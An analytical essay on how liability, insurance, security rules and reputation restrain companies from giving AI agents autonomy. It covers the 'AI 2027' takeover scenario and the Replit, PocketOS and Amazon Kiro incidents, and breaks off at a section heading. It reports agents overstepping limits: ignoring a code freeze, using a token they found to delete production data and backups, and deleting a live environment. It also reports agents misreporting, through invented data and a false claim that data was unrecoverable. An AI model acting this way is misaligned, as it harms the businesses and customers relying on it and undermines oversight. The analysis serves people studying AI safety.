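# Corporate Caution, Liability and Reputation as Limits on Autonomous AI Agents

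## Why companies limit what AI agents may do

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or another company's service. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and run experiments, and each company must decide what an agent may access, change or delete without asking a person. They limit agents partly because an unreliable agent wastes time, and partly because they fear lawsuits, claims that their insurer refuses to pay, breaches of security rules and public failures.

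The fear of loss matters to AI safety because many scenarios in which AI systems escape human control begin when a company that trains AI models hands its own research to agents and checks little of what they do. This fear makes those scenarios less plausible only if it restrains such a company, and not just businesses like shops and banks.

### One bug, one agent

Suppose an online shop's checkout page shows the wrong price when a customer enters a discount code, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent has to read the shop's code, find the fault, edit a file, run some tests and publish the corrected page. Each step requires a *permission*, which means that the agent is technically able to take the step and the company officially allows it. An agent can meet one of these conditions without the other. For example, the staff handbook may forbid agents to access customers' orders,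 while the agent's *credential* (a password, key or token that lets its holder into a system) still opens the orders database.

The *production system* is the live site that customers use, together with the database behind it. A careful shop has the agent work first in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be isolated from everything else, with a copy of the site and some made-up orders. Mistakes there do almost no harm, provided the isolation holds. The shop can also add an *approval step*, where the agent must wait for a person to agree before it continues. In this case, the engineer reads the change and clicks "publish" before the corrected page goes live. Finally, the shop can follow *least privilege*, the security rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires. An agent fixing a price display needs only the code of one page, so under this rule it would not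 be able to delete the orders database. In 2025, Replit's coding agent used that kind of power to delete a customer's live data.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that most of the benefit of automation disappears if a person must review every action. Either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor wins the business. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures between full review and none, including audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs when an agent crosses some threshold, and designs that make its changes reversible. The shop might keep hourly backups and stop any agent that alters more than fifty orders in a minute.

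### How a possible loss reaches the settings page

In a company like this, an engineering manager probably sets the agent's permissions, and she is unlikely to be thinking about tort law when she does. A *restraint* here means any expected loss that leads a company to withhold or withdraw a permission. The four main restraints are legal liability, insurance, security policy and reputation.

Legal liability affects her work through the company's lawyers. The shop is a *deployer*, a company that uses an agent in its own business, regardless of who trained the model. If orders disappear, customers may sue the shop, and so may a *third party*, someone who neither built the agent nor chose to use it but was harmed by it. The lawyers notice that the *developer*, the company that trained the model, has capped what it will repay, so they ask for a named employee to approve anything that involves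 customer data. Insurance affects her work through the finance department. At renewal, an insurer can ask whether software may change live data without approval and charge more if it may, or it can exclude AI losses, leaving the shop to cover them in full.

Security policy differs from the other three reasons because it is a rule rather than a loss. Companies adopt it to avoid losses, either because they have had break-ins before or because big customers will not sign a contract without proof of good practice. It is also the most direct of the four, since the security team issues the credentials and can refuse to issue one. Reputational damage is harder to plan for because no contract puts a figure on it. It usually leads to limits after a failure at the company or a competitor, when a chief executive who has just apologised in public orders the approval step restored.

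### A rule for dropping an approval step

A simple inequality brings these pressures together. A company that cares only about money removes an approval step when

V > p(sL + R)

Here V is what the company gains per year by letting the agent act alone, p is the yearly chance of a serious failure, L is the total loss such a failure causes everyone, s is the share of L the company bears, and R is the company's further loss from damage to its reputation and trouble with regulators. Liability law, contracts and insurance mostly determine s. Security measures lower p or L.

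The rule is a private version of a standard one in the economics of accidents. In *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), Steven Shavell calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. An approval step is a precaution with cost V. Shavell's test counts harm to everyone, whereas the company counts sL + R.

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the rule behaves.

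| Case | V | p | L | s | R | Expected cost to the company | Approval step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop bears the whole loss | $60,000 | 2% | $5m | 1 | 0 | $100,000 | stays |
| Shop bears a fifth | $60,000 | 2% | $5m | 0.2 | 0 | $20,000 | goes |
| Shop bears a fifth, with bad publicity | $60,000 | 2% | $5m | 0.2 | $3m | $80,000 | stays |

The agent is equally dangerous in all three cases. The shop drops the approval step when customers or an insurer bear four-fifths of the damage, and restores it when the shop also stands to lose $3m of future business.

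Now suppose V is $20m, as it might be for a developer whose agents speed up research on its next model. With p still at 2%, the company keeps the step only if sL + R exceeds $1bn. Competition between developers pushes V higher, because a few months' lead can be worth far more than the staff time saved. A developer may therefore drop the step without being reckless, even when the possible loss is many times what would lead a shop to keep it.

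The rule leaves out a lot. Strictly, p should be the extra chance of failure from removing the step, which is small if the engineer was approving everything unread. The value of p is also uncertain for a new agent. In the first case the break-even point is 1.2%, so a manager who estimates the risk at 1% drops the step, while one who estimates it at 2% keeps it. Companies can also reduce the potential loss. In the first case, a backup that cuts L from $5m to $1m lowers the expected cost at a 2% risk to $20,000, so the company can drop the step. Restricting an agent can therefore lead to better safeguards, which then allow it more autonomy.

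### When the loss is larger than the company

There is a further gap in the rule, and it matters most for the worst accidents. A company cannot lose more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what follows. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. An electric utility with $100m in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because $100m is the most it can forfeit. Lawyers call such a party "judgment-proof". With A for everything the company owns, the rule becomes

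V > p × min(sL + R, A)

If the first shop is liable for the full $5m but owns only $2m, its expected cost falls from $100,000 to $40,000. That is less than the $60,000 gain, so it drops the approval step. If the accident happens, the victims do not receive the other $3m.

In Shavell's model, a party chooses a level of care x, which costs x and lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that causes a loss L. The best level for society minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, where whoever causes the harm pays regardless of fault, a party with very few assets takes no care, and above some threshold care rises with wealth. A negligence rule, under which only the careless pay, gives a stronger incentive because proper care removes the liability entirely instead of making it less likely. Even a party with assets somewhat below L will therefore find full care worthwhile.

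Insurance only partly solves this problem. Someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to bear, so he may sensibly buy less cover or none. If he does buy it, he will take care if the insurer can observe his precautions and price the cover accordingly; otherwise, the cover weakens his incentive to do so. In Shavell's examples, an insurer can cheaply verify safety devices but may not be able to judge the training of a nuclear plant's operators. The same is probably true of AI agents, since an insurer can check that an approval step exists much more easily than it can check that anyone reads what they approve. Shavell (2005) also analyses minimum asset requirements, which keep parties out of the activity if they are too poor to pay for the harm they might cause.

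The leading AI developers own far more than the $1bn threshold in the invented research example, so the ceiling their assets place on liability hardly affects them for ordinary accidents, even very expensive ones. The ceiling matters for catastrophes on the scale that takeover scenarios describe, because the damage would exceed any company's assets, and harm beyond that point would not add to the developer's own losses.

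### A developer that hands over its research

Two works published in April 2025, *AI as Normal Technology* and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, gave very different pictures of how much autonomy companies will allow AI agents. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. It centers on OpenBrain, a fictional developer that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research.

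OpenBrain hands AI research over to its agents in stages. By early 2026, a model called Agent-1 speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace, and each researcher now manages a team of agents. By June, some 250,000 copies of Agent-3 write, test and publish code on their own, while people give high-level feedback and struggle to keep up with the results. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human, make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. By then, OpenBrain's agents have nearly complete *research autonomy*, the freedom to choose, run and build on AI research with little human approval.

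The story assumes that automating research brings enormous gains, which compound because better agents build better agents. It also assumes that OpenBrain is racing both American competitors and a Chinese company, so delay looks like defeat, and that people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. OpenBrain uses weaker models to monitor stronger ones, and its staff set traps to tempt the agents into misbehaving. But when a test turns up a problem, the company patches it and carries on, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop.

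Outsiders have little control over any of this, because most of it is *internal use*, meaning a developer's use of its own models, released or not, inside the company. OpenBrain's agreement to share models with Britain's AI safety institute covers only externally deployed models. *AI 2027* describes the US executive branch as more or less the only actor able to stop the company. By July 2027 the public disapproves of OpenBrain by a margin of 35 points, but the research continues. The scenario's consumer products are more restricted, and in 2025 its personal assistants still ask users to confirm purchases. In terms of the inequality, OpenBrain's V is vast and hardly anyone can make it bear L.

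### The case that accountability slows the handover

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish new AI methods, the products people build with them, and the adoption of those products by businesses and other users. They argue that adoption in consequential work takes decades. They cite about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, most of which still run on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Safety is a major reason, because complex models fail in ways that testing misses. For example, the health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as one of its inputs. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

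They therefore argue that organisations give a system access to important decisions only after it has performed reliably on less important ones, and send it back for redesign if it misbehaves at an early stage. They admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but expect the risk to deter them, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Where firms can shift the costs of an accident onto others, regulation and liability should make those firms bear them.

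Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a market that punished unsafe firms is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise, the self-driving division of General Motors, moved more aggressively. The Dispatch recounts that one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, and that California then suspended Cruise's operating licence. When the essay appeared, Cruise was about to shut down. Uber had already had to sell its self-driving unit, whose safety culture Narayanan and Kapoor call notoriously lax. In 2018 an Uber car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a highway near Phoenix, Arizona. According to the federal accident report, as described in Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars*, the software took her for an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and the car's automatic braking was off. The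 safety driver, who was there as a human check, was allegedly watching television on her phone and braked too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety contributes causally to commercial success, but four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Tesla, had been aggressive and was facing lawsuits whose cost nobody yet knew. US regulators were also investigating Waymo in 2026 over cars that passed stopped school buses, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. A regulator took Cruise off the road. Losing a licence costs a company far more than compensating one injured pedestrian, so in the inequality, R contributed much more than L to Cruise's failure.

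The paper also explains why the example may not apply elsewhere. After a car crash, the cause is fairly easy to trace and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. With social media, the harm is diffuse, researchers still argue about its causes, and market pressure did not make the companies careful. That pressure should also be weaker for research inside a developer's own data centre, because the public can't see it. But containment can fail. OpenAI's pause in 2026 came after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

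The two works also disagree less directly than their reputations suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is chiefly about the companies that deploy AI. They think its benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed at which methods improve is not central to their argument, and they worry more about races to deploy products than about races to develop methods. They accept that AI that conducts AI research could lead to unbounded acceleration, but think a gradual increase in automation is likelier. *AI 2027* places the decisive handover to AI in AI research, the area their argument covers least. A bank's tight limits on its agents are therefore not evidence against *AI 2027*, but similar limits on a developer's research agents would be, if the developer kept them even though they significantly slowed its work.

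### What the authors have revised

The *AI 2027* team has mostly revised its dates. In a November 2025 note, the team explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median estimates were later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure the pair later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

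The sharpest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, and they call for pausing or substantially slowing frontier development.

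They made that forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project had adopted a similar condition in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. It decided that its forecasts would from then on assume development as fast as is technically feasible. The dates therefore don't account for how much lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity might slow a developer. The milestone is also defined by usefulness. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones, and a company could reach it and still make its agents wait for approval.

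Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their thesis and stated its limits more clearly. Their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), restates the argument and explains why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find. A February 2026 paper they wrote with others, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability lags behind. This bears on p because an agent can score well on average and still fail too unpredictably to be left alone with a production system.

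By July, Narayanan (2026) had made the qualification explicit. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he writes that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously, but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same November day as the revised *AI 2027* forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will gather evidence on recursive self-improvement and on how fast AI spreads. They still expect the transformation of society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in AI capabilities.

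## Two deleted databases: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

Bad publicity is the hardest of the four restraints to quantify, but two accidents with coding agents show how it works. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose platform lets people build and run software in a browser, deleted a customer's live database. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor, a code editor from the US company Anysphere, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Both customers described the damage on X almost immediately, and within days two vendors had changed their products.

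### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community and events business for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he tried "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it to an agent in ordinary language. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) traces the next nine days through his posts. On 12 July he was delighted with a prototype that had taken him a few hours. By 17 July he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan, expected to spend about $8,000 a month at that rate, and said he didn't mind. On 18 July he complained that the agent had been covering up faults all day with invented data and false reports, and then he found that it had deleted his database.

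Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, published by his company, SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it kept changing code. When some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 on companies. The agent had access to the live records because each Replit app then used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised.

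Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. The agent replied that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described rollbacks as covering database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim. He told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew about AI, he would have challenged the agent's answer instead of relying on it.

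The loss was small. The Stack called "production" a rather grand word for a project that Lemkin had thrown together in days. It also noted that he never published his exact prompts, so outsiders cannot check how he worded the freeze. Once the rollback worked, L in the earlier inequality was close to zero. Replit's exposure was nearly all R, because a well-known figure in its target market was telling his followers that nobody could use the product for real work.

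### What Replit changed, and how fast

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly on 20 July, two days after Lemkin posted about the deletion. He called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). His staff had worked over the weekend on giving each app separate databases for development and live data, with the agent confined to the development database. The software company Tessl reported that the feature arrived on the Monday, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes it as a beta. Replit also made it easier to restore a whole project and gave the agent access to the company's documentation so that it would stop giving wrong answers about rollbacks.

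Replit took longer to deliver the planning mode that Masad had promised, releasing it on 5 September, seven weeks after the deletion (Replit, 2025). It lets a user discuss the work and draw up a task list, which the agent carries out only after the user switches to a separate build mode. The same release allowed the agent to work on nearly any codebase, when previously it could handle only certain templates. Within two months, Replit had taken away one of the agent's permissions but greatly widened the range of work it could do.

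Replit still separates the agent's test database from the live one. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. Changes to the database's structure, such as removing a column, still carry over from the test version to the live one when the user publishes the app, but Replit first flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user to approve it.

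The protection had gaps, though. Some older apps that users had copied from other apps kept sharing a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026. An app can also use an outside database through a credential the user supplies, in which case the protection presumably depends on what that credential allows.

### An instruction and a permission

None of these changes gave Lemkin the enforceable freeze he had asked for. On 20 July he wrote that users of apps like Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and seconds later the agent broke a new one. SaaStr still listed this as an open problem after Replit's fixes.

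Lemkin's warnings in the chat told the agent not to make changes, but they left its credentials the same, so a delete command still worked during the freeze. A model receives such a warning as text, along with the rest of the conversation, and its training makes it likely, but not certain, to comply. If the agent had lacked permission to delete data, the database would have rejected the command, however the model interpreted its instructions.

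Repeating an instruction helps less than it seems to, because the model reads every repetition in the same conversation, and whatever leads it to disregard the first probably leads it to disregard the rest. If a model ignored one warning in ten, the chance of it ignoring all eleven would be one in a hundred billion only if each warning worked independently of the others.

Companies still rely on instructions because they need no setup and are easy to change. An agent that cannot write to the live database also cannot repair it when no engineer is available, and somebody has to set up the second database, issue narrower credentials and handle the tasks those credentials block. Avoiding these drawbacks is part of V, the gain from letting the agent act alone.

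### PocketOS loses its bookings

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the equivalent of a hard disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's software.

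To do that, the agent needed a credential for Railway. It searched and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full control of the company's Railway account. The agent used it to send one command to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to control Railway. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, the whole thing took nine seconds. The volume held the live database, and the backups were deleted with it.

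Cursor and PocketOS had both given the agent written rules against this sort of action. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the rules it had broken and quoted one that forbade destructive "git commands" unless the user requested them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover the case. Instructions are also weak because someone has to anticipate the dangerous action and word the rule broadly enough to include it, whereas a token limited to editing domains blocks every other action by default.

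When critics on X told Crane that he had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. He was right in that nobody at PocketOS had meant the agent to use that token, but the agent had access as soon as it could read the file.

Most of the harm fell on third parties. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing his newest customers, even though their accounts no longer existed.

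### When it happened and how much came back

Accounts of the date differ by a day. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", and both Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page give 24 April. Leib (2026), in ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would place the deletion on Saturday, apparently counting from Crane's post. The article also wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product.

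The "30-hour outage" in many reports is also imprecise. Thirty hours is roughly the time between the deletion and Crane's post, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. By then his customers were working again, using a three-month-old backup. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Railway took two days to recover their more recent data.

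Yet Leib reports that Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both put the recovery at 30 minutes. That figure is compatible with the two-day delay after the agent's nine-second deletion, because the half-hour runs from when Cooper and Crane made direct contact. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports Railway's explanation that much of the delay arose because a support engineer believed someone was already working on the ticket.

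All of the data seems to have been recovered. Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters whether or not a customer has set up backups. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent's command had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. Crane announced the recovery himself, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* described the restoration as "apparently in full". Crane's first post was wrong about the permanent loss, but it was a fair reading of what he could see, and Railway's documentation did warn that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

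### Four companies and one command

Replit ran the agent, the database and the hosting, so it could fix the fault on its own. In the PocketOS case, four companies shared these functions. PocketOS, Cursor and Railway could each have prevented the deletion, and Anthropic could have made it less likely.

PocketOS controlled what the agent could read and whether backups existed elsewhere, but it left a powerful credential in a file the agent could reach and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane writes at length about the safety rules in his configuration but does not mention whether he had let commands run without approval. A person who saw the delete command might have stopped it. He blamed Cursor and, more heavily, Railway, and called mostly for vendors to make changes. He also contacted lawyers, though who was at fault is a separate question from what PocketOS could claim and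 whether any insurance would have covered the loss. Four days after the deletion, he told ABC News that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI and would use it every day.

Cursor controlled the software around the model, including its standing instructions and the rules on which commands need approval. Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He also recalls a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" but the agent ran more commands. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is meant to limit an agent to reading until the user approves, but can do so only if the software around the model enforces that limit correctly.

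Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor about PocketOS. In a forum thread about another deletion, *Your AI assistant completely deleted all my files from my computer*, a Cursor staff member described the agent as a tool that runs commands when the user asks or under rules the user sets. This description puts most of the responsibility on the customer.

Cursor later changed how it decides when to ask for approval. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* explains that commands on an approved list run at once, and others run in a sandbox where possible. A second AI model checks the rest and decides whether to allow the action, try another approach or ask the user. Cursor made this mode the default and presents it as safer and as a way for agents to work longer with fewer approval prompts. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), Cursor's documentation now describes the approved list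 and the checking model as best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries. Cursor has not linked any of this to PocketOS. The checking model might have caught the delete command, but it still relies on a model's judgement, so it is a stronger safeguard than an instruction but weaker than a real limit on permissions.

Anthropic controlled the model's tendencies, such as how reliably it follows rules and whether it treats a credential it finds as one it may use, but not where PocketOS kept the token or what the token could do. Live Science and ABC News asked Anthropic for comment but had received no reply when they published. None of the published accounts mentions a change to the model in response to the deletion.

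Crane stressed that he had been using the best model on the market, so nobody could tell him to buy a better one. Chandler notes that Opus 4.6 stopped being Anthropic's flagship in mid-April, but that hardly weakens Crane's point. According to The Stack, Replit's agent was also using Claude models when it deleted Lemkin's records. This probably reflects how widely coding tools use Claude more than how it compares with its rivals.

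Railway controlled the last safeguard. Its dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. Its API did not, because Railway had designed it for scripts, and when a script deletes a volume, an engineer has normally decided that it should. Abdelwahab admits that this assumption is less reliable with agents.

Crane's claim that every Railway token was all-powerful was not quite right. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens restricted to one workspace or one project, though he concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. But a token restricted to the live project could probably still have deleted the live volume. PocketOS needed the token to manage the domains of a live service, and Abdelwahab describes project tokens as limited by project and environment but doesn't mention limits on the type of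 action.

Railway responded quickly and fairly openly. Within four days it had added the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to deletions of backups. Cooper nevertheless called the culprit a "rogue customer AI" that had been given full access, which shifts some of the blame back to PocketOS. Railway promised to make it clearer what each token can reach. It later introduced access groups, which control which projects each team member can see, but warned in Railway's *Access groups* that they do not change what a workspace token can reach.

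Railway probably deserves the largest share of the blame for how bad the accident looked, since a delay it already offered elsewhere would have made the deletion only a nuisance. PocketOS is most to blame for making the deletion possible. The agent's search for a credential that nobody had given it should worry AI safety researchers most. Cursor and Anthropic said the least, although they were the two companies best placed to change that behaviour.

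### Whether publicity restrained anyone

Bad publicity clearly pushed Replit and Railway to act. Railway says in its release note, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), that it shipped the delay after seeing an agent delete a production database. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by 29 April. But Cooper said the improvements were already in development, and Replit had told Lemkin before its announcement that improvements were coming. So the publicity may mostly have sped up work that both companies already intended to do, which still helps customers who would otherwise have lost data in the meantime.

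Yet only one of the vendors' main changes plainly withdrew a permission, which is what a restraint is supposed to bring about.

| Change | What the agent can still do | Effect on a possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replit separates the databases | Change test data, but not live data | Mistakes stay in the test copy |
| Replit adds a planning mode | Change code once the user leaves the mode | None outside the mode |
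| Railway delays deletions through its API | Delete a live volume | Customer has 48 hours to undo it |
| Cursor adds Auto-review | Run more commands without asking | Depends on the sandbox and the checking model |

Railway's change reduces L without changing the agent's powers. Like the shop's backup in the earlier example, it gives a customer less reason to insist on an approval step. This is a sensible way to deal with deletions because a host can restore a deleted file from a copy. It would not help with a leaked password or a stolen model, because a backup cannot undo a leak or a theft.

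### Whether the lesson travelled

The two deletions were nine months apart. By the second, in April 2026, some people had learned part of the lesson of the first, or had reached it independently. Tessl described read-only planning modes as becoming normal in coding tools, and Anthropic had added one to its coding agent, Claude Code, the month before Tessl wrote. PocketOS also had its agent working in a staging environment, which is roughly what Lemkin lacked, but a single token still gave the agent access to production.

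After his own accident, Lemkin's company recommended giving agents minimal permissions at first and more as they prove reliable. This form of least privilege would have helped PocketOS. Replit could impose its fix on all its users because it owned the platform, but it had no control over Railway's API or a file on a PocketOS computer. The PocketOS case suggests that the problem was not limited to Replit or to amateurs building apps by chat, as a reader of Lemkin's story could easily have concluded in 2025. Crane was a professional who believed he had proper safeguards.

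Other companies made related mistakes between these two incidents. In March 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, lost the site's whole production database when a Claude Code agent was trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud division restored the data within a day. Chandler observes that none of Grigorev's precautions afterwards involved the agent. Grigorev added backups in more places, daily tests that they could be restored, and deletion protection in his cloud settings. He also wrote that he had relied too much on the agent for commands he should have run himself.

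Another Cursor user had a similar accident on 13 May, 19 days after the PocketOS deletion. The user typed "sync" to a Cursor agent on a live Windows server. According to the user's report, *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, the agent tried to delete one folder, got the quotation marks in its command wrong, and began deleting from the root of the main drive. It deleted about 250 gigabytes, including part of Cursor itself. The user had been running the agent with administrator rights. Cursor's staff advised against that, asked whether commands had been set to run automatically, and said that engineers were working on better guardrails. The data loss resulted from a badly quoted command rather than a deliberate deletion, but least privilege would have limited the damage here too.

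In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started with that question to Railway, one customer reported adding a second kind of backup after reading Crane's post, and others asked for keys with narrower permissions. Another thought people would be fine if they kept their production key out of stray files, but that depends on nobody overlooking a copy.

### What the incidents cannot measure

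Nobody knows how often agents work on live systems without breaking anything, because people don't report uneventful runs. Suppose the public learns of 100 deletions in a year. If agents carried out a million tasks with access to live data, about one task in 10,000 ended in a reported deletion. If they carried out a billion, the rate was one in ten million. A shop whose agent does 1,000 such tasks a year would face a yearly risk of about 9.5% in the first case and 0.01% in the second. The break-even risk for the first shop in the earlier table was 1.2%, so the same 100 reports could justify either keeping or dropping its approval step, depending on how many tasks agents carried out.

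Larger collections of incidents have the same problem. Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which counted 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. A rising count could mean that agents are behaving worse, that more people are using them, or that more people are reporting incidents. Information Age mentions a study in which researchers gave agents access to files and online accounts, and some of the agents ran destructive commands. Such tests show that agents can do this, and they could in principle yield a rate, but only for the tasks and permissions the researchers chose.

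The reports also vary in quality. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists significant data loss, whereas the AI Incident Database records that Railway helped recover the data. The main witnesses had interests to protect. Lemkin was writing for his own audience, Crane had called his lawyers, and Railway was reassuring its customers.

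The agents' confessions are even weaker evidence, though they were popular with newspapers. Live Science cautions that such a system generates text from patterns in its training and the current conversation, and may apologise because the user seems to want an apology. Replit's agent also wrote, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered, so its statement that it had "panicked" is a poor basis for explaining why it deleted the database.

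Incident reports also miss most of the restraint that companies exercise. If a company reads about PocketOS and quietly revokes its agents' access to production, no database will list the accident this prevents. Small firms and individual users are overrepresented among the visible cases because they post on X when things go wrong, while companies with security departments and reasons to keep quiet are probably underrepresented.

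## Amazon and US banks: access rules after agents failed

Jason Lemkin and the founder of PocketOS learned how much their agents could do only when their data disappeared. Large companies employ security staff to decide in advance what agents can do, but some have been caught unprepared too. In 2026 Amazon and several US banks tightened their rules on what agents may access. Amazon was responding to outages on its own systems, and the banks mainly to a break-in at another company.

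### Kiro deletes a live environment

In mid-December 2025, customers in mainland China lost access for 13 hours to Cost Explorer, a tool for analysing spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. According to the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026), engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

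In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, describes the operation as a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds an environment from a written specification. This is an ordinary way to clear a fault in a test environment, because nobody is using it, but in a production system it leaves customers without service until the rebuild finishes.

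Kiro typically needs two people to approve a change before it goes live, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026). In this case it had inherited the elevated permissions of the engineer running it, which a configuration error had made broader than intended, so it could act without that approval.

Amazon replied publicly that user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", caused the event, not AI. It said someone had set up a role (a named bundle of permissions) incorrectly, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon added that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Quinn objects that this region was the whole of AWS's separate mainland China partition.

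Amazon employees also told the newspaper about an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS. By March, the newspaper was reporting a narrower denial, that the second incident had not affected any AWS service that customers use.

### Bad access or bad judgement

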